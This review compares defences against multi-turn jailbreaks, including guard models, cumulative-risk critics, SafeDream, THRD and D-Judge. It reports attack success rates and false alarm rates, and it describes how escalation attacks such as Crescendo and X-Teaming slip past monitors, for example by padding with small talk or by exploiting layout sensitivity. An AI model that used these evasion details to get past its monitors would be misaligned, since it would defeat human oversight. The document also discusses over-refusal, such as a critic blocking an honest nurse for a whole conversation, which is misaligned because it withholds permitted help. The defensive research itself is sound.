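| Attack on GPT-4.1 | ASR with no critic | ASR with STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 18% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 14% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 90% |

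STREAM did well against Crescendo, which escalates gradually, but barely reduced the success of X-Teaming, which adjusts to the replies. Its success against ActorAttack is less impressive because ActorAttack was one of the sources of the training dialogues. The 51.2% reduction in the study's abstract is relative and applies only to GPT-4.1. On the two other target models, the average attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 57%. Every ASR is an even number of percentage points, which suggests about 50 attempts per attack, so small differences mean little.

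Some of the gap between models may come from how readily the target acts on a warning, since a critic that only advises can be right and still be ignored. Kuo and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge harm, including in its own replies, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply received the worst possible score.

The raters who labelled the dialogues knew the attacker's aim from the start, so they could recognise an innocent-looking opening as the beginning of an attack. The critic isn't given that information. If its training dialogues all come from attacks, it may learn that such openings are suspicious in general, and the tutoring service's honest teacher would receive the same warning as the pupil. When Kuo and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's general abilities, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. But MMLU doesn't include harmless conversations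 that resemble attacks, where false alarms are most likely.

Kim's *Defensive M2S* borrows from *M2S*, which condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages that often still worked. If a condensed conversation keeps enough of its meaning to jailbreak a model, a guard model might recognise the attack from it too. Kim listed the user's messages without the replies and fine-tuned three guard models of 8 billion parameters on these lists, which could use hyphens, numbers or a layout like computer code.

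On the *SafeDialBench* attacks, condensing the conversations cut the number of tokens that Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, processed per conversation from 3,231 to 173. The condensed training data came to 169,000 tokens, against 15.7 million for full conversations. The training comparison overstates the saving because it assumes that a developer using full conversations must generate all the missing replies and train on every stage of each conversation. With *n* turns, *U* tokens per user message and *R* per reply, training on every stage takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 × (*U* + *R*) tokens, while one condensed list takes about *nU*. A developer could instead train on each full conversation only once, which would remove most of the difference.

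Detection was much less reliable. The table gives the share of *SafeDialBench* attacks that each guard model caught, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Code layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

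Compression beat the full conversation in one set-up out of nine. In that set-up, replacing the hyphens with numbers lowered detection from 93.8% to 33.6%, although the user's words were identical. A critic that had learned to recognise harmful intent shouldn't depend so heavily on punctuation. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard on all three layouts together, which might have fixed the problem, it caught only 31.4% of attacks in the hyphen layout. The Qwen3Guard comparison is also odd because the full-conversation version scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while the other models' scores varied.

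Kim reports no false alarm rate on *SafeDialBench*, so the 93.8% could partly reflect a tendency to flag harmless content too. On a much smaller set of 195 conversations, Llama Guard with condensed input caught 98% of attacks and flagged only 1 to 2% of harmless conversations. The same approach caught less than a quarter of the *SafeDialBench* attacks, so a critic's success on a small set of familiar attacks is a poor guide to its performance on others.

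Without the replies, this critic may also miss the point at which the target model begins to comply, as Kim acknowledges. It can suggest that a user has harmful intent, but it can't distinguish a refusal from a full answer, so it can't replace a critic that judges replies.

Hu and colleagues, at the security company Zscaler, built a hierarchical detector that keeps both sides of the conversation and reduces computation in a different way. Standard language models compare every token with every other, an operation called attention. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, so each layer of the model compares about 37.7 million pairs.

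Their detector first processes each message separately, which needs only about 1.6 million pairs, and produces a short numerical summary of the message. A smaller network then compares the summaries in order, so it can detect a change of direction or a return to a subject the target model had refused to discuss. This network can also use individual words from any message. It combines everything into one probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

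The team trained both levels using only the conversation's label and ordinary cross-entropy. The harmless half of the data included generated conversations that look like attacks, with rising complexity or polite persistence, but have no harmful purpose. These should help with the problem of the honest teacher. The test used 14,038 other conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Flagged conversations that were jailbreaks | Harmless conversations flagged |
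|---|---|---|---|
| Full hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The first two columns are recall and precision. Their F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.9394 for the full detector and 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7.

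The study's most useful result is that the detector's recall was 16.5 percentage points higher than with a simple average. Both versions used the same type of network to read each message, so the gain came from how the detector related the messages to one another. When it compared the summaries but couldn't look back at individual words, it still caught 90.8% of jailbreaks, but it flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations. The words apparently help the detector recognise harmless conversations that are structured like attacks.

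The detector's lead over Claude is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues had trained the detector on nearly 100,000 examples of the task, while Claude had no such training. More than half of the jailbreaks in the test were generated, and the training data covered the same kinds of attack. The team removed test conversations that shared an opening or closing message with the training set, but two generated conversations can follow the same pattern without sharing a sentence. The detector may therefore do worse on new kinds of attack.

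A false alarm rate of 2.8% would also be far too high for a critic that blocks replies for everyone. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a jailbreak. Among a million conversations, the detector would catch 921 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 28,000 harmless conversations, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Its precision of 95.9% depends on a test set in which 42% of conversations are attacks.

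The labels also don't match the decision the detector has to make. Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as a jailbreak if the target model gave harmful content at any point, but in use the detector doesn't read the latest reply. If the harm would first appear in that reply, the detector has to predict it from the history. The detector can therefore intervene before the target model answers, but it also stops some users whom the target model would have refused anyway.

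### Which turn should carry the label?

A single label for a conversation doesn't show which turns made it harmful. Dividing responsibility for an outcome among the steps that led to it is called the credit assignment problem. In the tutoring conversation, the outline leads up to the forbidden essay, and the finished paragraphs provide it. A model trained on a label that applies equally to both learns to judge outlines as harshly as essays.

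For its defence, *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) labels turns that prepare harm separately from the turn that delivers it, so that a model can learn to respond early to a developing risk without treating it as harm already done. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness, but it used these labels to train the target model, so the result doesn't show that a critic would benefit from them.

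A critic could use this distinction to monitor a conversation more closely after a preparatory turn and block only the turn that delivers the harm. The difficulty is the same as with the two replies about bread prices, but spread over a whole conversation. An outline counts as preparation only because of what the pupil asks for later, and a teacher may request an outline in exactly the same words. The softmax-weighted loss lets the probe rate the conversation as harmless until the evidence appears, which avoids flagging the teacher but gives no early warning. Labels for preparatory turns provide that warning, but they will produce false alarms unless the training data also contain harmless conversations that begin in the same way.

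Other ways to train the target model use labels differently. *TRACE*, in which the model assesses the conversation before it replies, creates one training example for each turn, containing the history up to that point, and rewards the model when its action matches the correct one for that turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) avoids turn labels and rewards the model's decision to comply or refuse according to the known label of the whole conversation. In its tests, letting the model deliberate without committing to a decision recovered little of the protection. An unrelated method, also called *TRACE*, uses no multi-turn data. It spreads credit over the words of a safe reply, so that the first words of a refusal receive credit for what follows them. It had the lowest ASR among the compared methods in all 35 pairings of five models with seven multi-turn attacks.

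This last result suggests that turn labels aren't always necessary for a target model, which only has to reply safely to the input it receives. A critic meant to warn of harm before it occurs needs them more, but there is little evidence from critics. Hu and colleagues built a component that could learn from turn labels but left it switched off. Kuo and colleagues' severity scores can separate a mild preparatory turn from a dangerous one, but their main comparisons don't show how much of STREAM's improvement came from those scores and how much from the generated reasoning.

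## How does a critic add up risk across turns?

A critic that scores each turn separately needs a rule for combining the scores into one decision about the conversation. The simplest rules flag the conversation when the highest or mean score passes a threshold. Both can miss an attack in which the risk rises slowly.

Suppose a critic scores five turns of an attack at 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.70. No turn reaches the threshold, and the mean is 0.41. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would catch the attack but also stop harmless users. For example, a student who asks one startling question about poison while studying the Borgias might produce the scores 0.10, 0.65, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, and the 0.65 is higher than any score in the attack.

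The mean handles the pupil better, whose conversation averages 0.24, but an attacker can lower it. If the same attack follows ten turns of small talk at 0.10 each, its mean falls to 0.20, below the pupil's. Giving later turns more weight helps a little, but Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average never exceeds the highest score in it, whatever the weights. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after both two turns and twenty, so persistence does not raise the risk score.

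### The cumulative sum

Statisticians met the same problem in factories, where a machine may drift out of adjustment without producing any single part that is obviously bad. Their solution was the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far each measurement exceeds what is normal:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the risk score of turn *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the critic subtracts at every turn. The total starts at 0 and can't go below it. With *k* = 0.30 and an alarm level of 0.60, the two conversations develop as follows.

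| Turn | Attack: risk | Attack: *S* | Pupil: risk | Pupil: *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |

The attack's total passes the alarm level at the fifth turn. The pupil's question raises the total to 0.35, but two ordinary turns bring it back to 0.

Small talk at the start no longer helps the attacker, because the total stays at 0 until the risk exceeds *k*. Without that floor, ten turns with a risk of 0.10 each would lower the total to −2.0, and the attack would raise it only to −1.45.

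The allowance has drawbacks. If a harmless turn at 0.05 followed every turn at 0.55, the total would rise to 0.25 and return to 0 each time, and the critic would never raise an alarm. The critic could also raise a false alarm. A nurse with many questions about overdoses might score a steady 0.32, which adds 0.02 per turn and reaches the alarm level after 30 turns. A larger *k* would prevent this false alarm but make slow attacks easier to miss.

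Adding up scores is also useless if the scores contain no evidence. Corll's own rule takes the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, with bonuses for signs such as a steady rise. Four turns at 0.5 then give 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.7. The rule caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. But the turn scores come from searching for fixed word patterns, and Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories those patterns cover. The rule caught none of the attacks in a collection of gradual-escalation attacks, because their wording was innocuous and every turn scored 0.

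Unlike the cumulative sum, Corll's rule also doesn't protect against small talk, because harmless turns reduce the share of suspicious ones. Of the 54 attacks it missed, 15 began with harmless turns that lowered this share.

### SafeDream: a running total with a look ahead

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each turn using the target model's activations instead of its text. It runs in four steps before each reply.

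The system first reads the activations at one layer of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, after the user's latest message. It compresses these 3,584 numbers into 69, called the "safety state". Five of them measure directions in the activations that earlier research linked to refusal, and the system learns the other 64 from examples.

A small network then converts the safety state into a risk *r* between 0 and 1. The network learned from replies that three other classifiers had labelled as harmful or not.

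In the third step, the system converts the risk to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a cumulative sum. The allowance is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If a typical harmless turn has a risk of 0.05, the allowance is about −2.9. A turn with a risk of 0.20 has log-odds of about −1.4, so it adds 1.5 to the total, even though it is four times as likely to be safe as harmful by the network's estimate.

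The fourth step applies only when the total is high but still below the alarm level. A second network, which has learned how the safety state changes from turn to turn, predicts how the conversation might continue. It draws three user messages at random from known attacks, predicts the state after each, and works out where the total would end. It does this eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with messages from harmless conversations. The system raises an early alarm if the two groups end far enough apart:

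*V* = (mean total after hostile continuations) − (mean total after harmless continuations)

A large *V* means that the target model would probably comply with a harmful request if the user turned hostile, but it is little evidence of whether this user will. The pupil and the attacker could reach the same state, and the system would then stop both, so the main protection for honest users is the requirement that the total is already high.

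Yan and colleagues use the detection lead, *c* − *t*, to measure how early an alarm comes, where *t* is the turn of the first alarm and *c* is the first turn in which at least two of the three classifiers label the reply harmful. The table gives results on XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 conversations generated with X-Teaming. WildGuard is a guard model that judges each turn separately. TARS is a way of training the target model to be safer, and Yan and colleagues count each refusal by the trained model as an alarm.

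| Detector | Mean lead, in turns | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | −0.53 | 72.6% | 22.4% |
| TARS | 0.38 | 85.4% | 5.9% |
| SafeDream | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDream without imagined continuations | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| SafeDream without the cumulative sum | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeDream with hostile continuations only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

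On two other sets of attacks, SafeDream's mean lead was 1.20 and 1.06 turns.

The cumulative sum made SafeDream slower and less sensitive but nearly halved its false alarms. That is a reasonable trade, though a higher threshold on single turns would also have reduced false alarms. Yan and colleagues did not compare the two versions at the same false alarm rate, so the test doesn't show that adding up scores separates attacks from harmless conversations better than judging each turn alone.

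False alarms more than tripled when hostile continuations were not compared with harmless ones. Removing the continuations altogether also raised false alarms, from 7.9% to 10.2%, although it should have lowered them, because under the published rule continuations can only add alarms. The risk network itself probably got worse, since it also trains on imagined conversations.

Much of the evidence was in the order of the turns. When Yan and colleagues shuffled them, the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that processed each turn separately did little better than chance. They had paired every attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic, so the topic alone couldn't identify the attacks. However, GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the team regenerated any that a classifier flagged. This removed the harmless conversations that look alarming, which cause the most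 trouble in practice. SafeDream was also trained on other conversations from the same collections, while the guard models were not.

### Is an earlier alarm always better?

SafeDream judges the conversation before the target model replies, so a lead of 0 is enough to stop the first harmful reply. Any larger lead means blocking at least one reply that the classifiers would have considered harmless. This can be worthwhile, for example if the earlier replies would give the attacker useful background. But a large lead doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because a detector that refused every first message would have the largest lead possible.

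*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks, therefore credits an alarm only if it falls within a set window. In its example, the harm occurs around message 68. An alarm at message 71 is too late, and one at message 25 is acceptable if the evidence is already there, but an alarm at message 1 is far too early because it would disrupt legitimate work. A chat critic also needs a limit on how early it can raise an alarm. In the tutoring service, an alarm when the pupil asks what makes a good history essay would come many turns early, and it would be a false alarm for nearly everyone who asks that question.

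The lead also depends strongly on what counts as harmful. If a reply counts as harmful when any one of the three classifiers flags it, SafeDream's mean lead on XGuard-Train drops from 1.11 to −1.53 turns. If all three must flag it, the lead rises to 1.54. SafeDream stays ahead of the other methods under all three rules, but a drop of more than two and a half turns is very large when conversations average only about five. The claim that SafeDream gives a full turn's warning therefore holds only for some definitions of harm. The classifiers also label each reply without the rest of the conversation, so they could miss harm that only the context reveals.

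### THRD: three judgements and one formula

SafeDream needs the target model's activations and thousands of labelled conversations. The THRD defence of Ma and colleagues needs neither, because it prompts a language model to make three judgements:

- how risky the latest message is, on a scale from 1 to 5 (*R*)
- whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent
- whether the previous reply may have helped towards harm.

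If the second or third judgement is bad, it contributes a fixed penalty, and the formula combines the penalties into a single number, Ω. The risk score for the turn is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × Ω

The bracket shrinks as *R* grows, so history matters most when the latest message looks harmless. Suppose earlier turns have produced Ω = 2. A message with *R* = 1 then scores 3, one with *R* = 3 scores 4, and one with *R* = 5 scores 5, the same as with no history. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. It therefore refuses the message with *R* = 3, which it would have answered with extra safety instructions in a new conversation.

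THRD has two further rules that take into account more than the previous turn. It adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns, and once it has refused, it refuses everything else in that conversation. It does not keep a running total, as a cumulative sum would. It accounts for earlier turns mainly through the second judgement, for which the model rereads the whole conversation every time.

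Ma and colleagues tested THRD against X-Teaming and against Tempest, an attacker that explores many branches of a conversation. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench.

| Attack and requests | Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | Qwen2.5-7B, THRD | Llama-3-8B, no defence | Llama-3-8B, THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | 100% | 4.0% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| X-Teaming, AdvBench | 98.0% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.2% |
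| Tempest, HarmBench | 84.3% | 2.1% | 84.7% | 0.6% |
| Tempest, AdvBench | 90.0% | 0.5% | 73.0% | 1.0% |

These attack success rates (ASRs) are very low, and Ma and colleagues tested which parts of the system were responsible by removing some of them. Against X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B, the score for the latest message alone reduced the ASR from 86.7% to 33.3%. Adding the judgements of the history and of the previous reply reduced it to 1.6%. Removing only the history judgement raised it to 26.1%, and removing only the rule of permanent refusal raised it to 5.2%. In this system, judging the conversation's history clearly added protection that scoring the latest message did not provide.

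The order of the earlier turns hardly mattered for THRD. When Ma and colleagues shuffled them, Tempest's ASR rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. They take this as confirmation that THRD uses the sequence, but the differences are so small that it is safer to conclude that THRD mostly responds to the content of the earlier turns. SafeDream showed a large drop after shuffling, so the importance of order seems to depend on the detector.

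THRD's effect on harmless users is less certain than its low ASR. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose by only 2.8 percentage points on each model. But XSTest consists of single messages, so it tests neither the history judgement nor permanent refusal. If THRD wrongly refuses a nurse once, it refuses everything the nurse asks for the rest of the conversation. Ma and colleagues do not measure how often this would happen, but they accept that the rule may be too strict for general-purpose assistants. THRD also takes about 15 to 22 seconds per turn, most of it spent rereading the history.

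They compared THRD only with two defences designed for single messages, and no attacker in the tests adapted to THRD's prompts or scores.

### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A running total measures how suspicious a conversation has become. TurnGate instead checks whether the next reply would give the user a harmful capability that the earlier replies had not yet provided. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate as a trained monitor that reads the history together with the candidate reply and blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm.

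*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a split-up attack as a series of requests that accomplish a harmful aim *h* together but not individually. If we apply this definition to replies, the critic should block the first turn *t* at which replies 1 to *t* together are sufficient for *h*. In the tutoring service, the outline and the opening paragraph don't yet amount to an essay. If the pupil collects one paragraph after another, the critic should block the reply that would complete the essay.

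This approach suits people who ask several related questions out of curiosity, because they can continue until the answers actually add up to something dangerous. It gives less protection when partial help is already valuable. The monitor also has to estimate what would be sufficient without access to what the user already knows or has obtained elsewhere. If the user already has half the knowledge, the decisive turn comes much earlier than it appears to from the transcript. Guida and colleagues did not include TurnGate in their tests.

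*SpecGuard* also requires evidence from the reply, but it uses written rules instead of a learned decision. It first converts each exchange into facts from a list of 15, such as that the user has stated a harmful aim or that the assistant has given step-by-step detail. Ten rules then describe forbidden patterns in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. A typical form is **F**(*p* ∧ **X***q*), which means that *p* holds at some turn and *q* holds at the next. For the tutoring service, *p* could be "the user wants a finished essay to hand in" and *q* could be "the assistant supplies a finished paragraph".

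Each rule covers only one turn or two neighbouring turns, but some of the facts summarise earlier history, for example that an aim stated long ago is still active. No rule can fire on the user's words alone. When a rule fires, the system can identify it and the turns that satisfied it, which a numerical score doesn't show. The logic is exact, but it depends on facts that the first stage extracts from ordinary language, and these can be wrong.

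### What a barrier function guarantees

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) borrow a method from control engineering, where a barrier function keeps a machine out of dangerous states. Their neural barrier function represents a conversation as a point that moves with every turn, and filters out messages that would move the point across a learned boundary.

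In its simplest form, a barrier function *B* gives each state a number, and the safe region is all states with *B* ≥ 0. The controller allows an action only if the predicted next state also has *B* ≥ 0. If the system starts inside the region and every allowed action keeps it inside, it stays inside for any number of steps. This property is useful for a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks because it doesn't weaken as the conversation gets longer.

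The guarantee applies to points in the mathematical model. It extends to the actual text only if the state captures everything about the conversation that matters for safety, the prediction of the next state is right, and the boundary separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. An engineer can often derive a robot arm's motion from physics and measure its distance to the wall, but for conversations, networks have to learn the state, the prediction and the boundary from examples. An attack unlike those examples may stay inside the "safe" region while the target model writes harmful text.

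Tests by other teams fit this description. *TRACE* reports that the neural barrier function reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the average conceals extreme differences:

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, no defence | ASR, neural barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
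| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 87.4% |

ICON places a harmful request in an authoritative-looking context. The filter stopped ICON almost completely but barely affected X-Teaming, so the learned boundary evidently covers only some styles of attack.

### When the target model does the tracking

*TRACE* has the target model assess the conversation before it replies, instead of using a separate critic. He and colleagues' credit-assignment method has the same name but is unrelated.

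The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types. It then writes the strongest case that the user's purpose is innocent and the strongest case that it is harmful, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive the risk score, which ranges from 1 to 5. The model answers fully at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. Writing out both cases should prevent the model from settling on its first reading and then justifying it.

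The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 harmless ones that touched on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example reasoning for these conversations, and the model first learned to imitate it. The model then trained on rewards for accurate risk scores, correctly identified signs and replies that matched the right action. The reward for replies had the largest weight.

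Across seven attacks, the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best competing defence, a safety-trained model called STAIR, had an average of 31.4%. Imitation alone would have lowered the average only to 29.0%, so the rewards accounted for much of the gain. The training data included nothing from two of the attacks, and the ASR for these was 20.0% and 19.2%. The same training reduced Qwen3-8B's average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

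The model flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh, compared with almost none in harmless conversations. On two collections of harmless requests that look harmful, it complied fully 93.3% of the time, about the same as before training, compared with 53.1% for STAIR. As with THRD, these requests were single messages, and a long, honest conversation about a sensitive subject would be a harder test.

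*TRACE* and THRD use similar evidence, but their results against X-Teaming differ widely, at 20.8% and 1.6% respectively on two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The difference is hard to interpret because the studies used different judges and requests, and THRD never resumes a conversation after a refusal. *TRACE* avoids running a second model, but it has to retrain the target model, which then writes an average of 251 extra tokens for a harmless turn and 521 during an attack. A user who knows the format of the written assessment could also try to manipulate it.

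### Do trackers beat a good guard model?

All these methods are based on the assumption that a critic works better when it follows the conversation. In *D-Judge* (2026), Gong, Wei and colleagues compared two detectors that track the conversation's history, the neural barrier function and Temporal Context Awareness, with ordinary guard models that judge one turn at a time. Temporal Context Awareness rescores the whole conversation's risk at each turn. The attackers targeted GPT-4o and pursued 159 harmful aims from HarmBench.

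| Defence | Average ASR | Crescendo | Chain of Attack | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 81.8% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40.4% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 58.0% | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| WildGuard | 46.1% | 63.5% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 34.0% | 13.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.1% | 71.1% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 25.8% | 17.0% |
| Neural barrier function | 50.2% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 64.8% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
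| Temporal Context Awareness | 54.2% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 67.7% | 34.0% | 19.5% |
| D-Judge | 8.6% | 12.0% | 6.3% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Apart from D-Judge, Qwen3Guard had the lowest average of all the defences tested, including several that the table omits. It beat both trackers on every attack, even on Crescendo, where gradual escalation should favour a detector that remembers earlier turns.

This result is stronger evidence against these two trackers than against tracking in general, because they differ from Qwen3Guard in training and design as well as in their use of history. A guard model can also do well on a long attack without remembering any of it, since the attack usually has to end with a harmful reply. The result does show that memory can't make up for judging each turn poorly, as Corll's rule had already shown in a more extreme form.

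The ranking changes with the guard model. In *TRACE*'s tests, the neural barrier function had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 50.6%, slightly lower than the 55.1% for a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations. Guida and colleagues got mixed results when they tested their own versions of THRD and Temporal Context Awareness on two sets of 50 multi-turn attacks.

| Defence | ASR, SafeMT attacks | ASR, human-written attacks | Harmless requests refused |
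|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| ShieldGemma | 22% | 44% | 18% |
| THRD-style tracker | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Temporal Context Awareness-style tracker | 24% | 50% | 14% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 2% | 14% | 8% |

Granite Guardian, which reads one message at a time, matched the better tracker on the first set and beat it on the second, while refusing about the same share of harmless requests. The gap on the second set was only seven attacks out of 50, and the THRD-style version did much worse than THRD did in its creators' own tests, perhaps because the attacks or the model making the judgements differed.

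Guida and colleagues blame the trackers' results on averaging, which lets harmless turns dilute a warning. That criticism applies to a mean, but not to THRD's published formula, in which history can only raise the latest message's score. Their own Cognitive Firewall doesn't use scores. It runs separate checks on the user's aim, claims of special authority, escalation over the whole conversation and the candidate reply, and blocks if any check flags a problem. One check therefore can't cancel another's warning, but the false alarms add up. If four independent checks each wrongly flagged 3% of harmless requests, the system would refuse 11.5% of them. The firewall actually refused 8%, a lower rate than every tracker and guard in the table except Llama Guard 3, which refused only 3% but stopped fewer of the human-written attacks than Granite Guardian.

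One of the firewall's checks reads the conversation history, so the firewall's success suggests that the history is worth reading. THRD's results without its history judgement support the same conclusion. Both findings, like the D-Judge comparison, come from teams testing their own systems.

D-Judge's 8.6% comes from misleading the attacker, since D-Judge neither tracks risk nor blocks anything. Many automated attackers send each reply to their own judge model, which scores how close the attack is to its goal, and use the score to plan the next message. D-Judge rewrites the target model's replies so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to such a judge. An attacker may then stop early because the score wrongly indicates success, or continue with an approach that doesn't work. Gong and colleagues measured the ASR on the original reply when the attack ended, so a misled attacker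 counted as a failure.

These rewrites come from a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pairs of replies that had the same meaning but that Llama Guard scored differently. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other, and the system tries again if they don't.

Part of the effect comes from the attack stopping early. When Gong and colleagues made X-Teaming continue after its judge had awarded the top score, its ASR rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still far below the 73.0% without a defence. The effect also depends on the attacker's judge. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 in that role, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's ASR only from 65.2% to 34.8%.

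D-Judge can't replace a critic, because a harmful reply keeps its meaning and still reaches the user. It works by misleading an attacker's judge model, so it doesn't help against a person who reads the replies directly. Gong and colleagues also expect it to fail against attackers who perfect their messages on another model first and then send them without relying on feedback.

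## How can a critic choose among candidate replies?

Belaire and colleagues' Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS) chooses among candidate replies instead of blocking bad ones. In every turn, it first chooses among guesses at what the user wants, then among replies written for the chosen guess.

DCGS needs only the target model's text output and does not change its weights. The critics run on a separate language model, so a small open model can choose among the replies of a large commercial one.

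### A conversation as a series of decisions

DCGS comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Belaire and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a problem that requires several decisions in a row:

- The state *s* is the whole conversation so far.
- The action *a* is the target model's reply.
- The next state is the old conversation plus the reply and the user's next message. During training, another language model plays the user.
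- The reward *r* is a number that rates the reply.
- The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The team used 0.99.

The quantity to maximise is the return, *r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …, which adds up the rewards from the current turn onwards.

Two replies can earn the same reward at the current turn but have different returns. Suppose a pupil asks the tutoring assistant for an outline. The target model could assume that the pupil wants to learn planning, or that the pupil wants a structure to fill in. Either outline is allowed and earns a reward of 1. After the first, the pupil asks about evidence and gets another allowed reply, which also earns 1. After the second, the pupil asks for the full opening section, the model writes it, and the reward is 0. The returns are 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 for the first outline and 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 for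 the second.

A critic trained on single-turn rewards would rate the two outlines the same, but one trained on returns can learn to prefer the first before the assistant has broken any rule. This doesn't require anyone to label the outline as a preparatory turn, but it does require the simulated users in training to then behave as real users would.

### One turn of DCGS

At the start of a turn, the target model reads the conversation and writes *K* guesses at the user's intent (five by default). Each guess contains an inference and an instruction for the next step, such as "the pupil plans to hand this in; discuss the structure but don't write the paragraph". The user does not see the guesses.

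Ideally, the system would consider every possible guess *g* and weigh it by its probability:

P(*a* | *s*) = Σ<sub>g</sub> P(*a* | *s*, *g*) × P(*g* | *s*)

There are far too many possible sentences for that, so the *K* guesses stand in for all of them.

The first critic gives each guess a score *Q*(*s*, *g*), its estimate of the return from acting on that guess. The system then draws one guess at random, with probabilities given by a softmax:

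P(*g*<sub>i</sub>) = exp(*Q*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*Q*<sub>j</sub>)

If three guesses have scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.22 and 0.61. These add up to 4.55, so the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13. A guess drawn without the critic would score 0.23 on average. With the softmax, the expected score is 0.60 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 0.2 − 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

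The target model then writes *K* replies that follow the chosen guess. A second critic scores them, and the system draws one by the same rule and sends it to the user.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced this sampling rule with a temperature τ, which divides every score before the exponential is taken. At a temperature of 0.25, the three probabilities become 96%, 4% and less than 1%. As τ approaches 0, the rule approaches best-of-n, which always picks the top candidate. DCGS in effect uses τ = 1. If every turn offered the three scores in the example, it would have a 51% chance of picking the lowest-scoring candidate at least once in five turns. An attacker needs only one success, though the second critic may still prevent a harmful reply.

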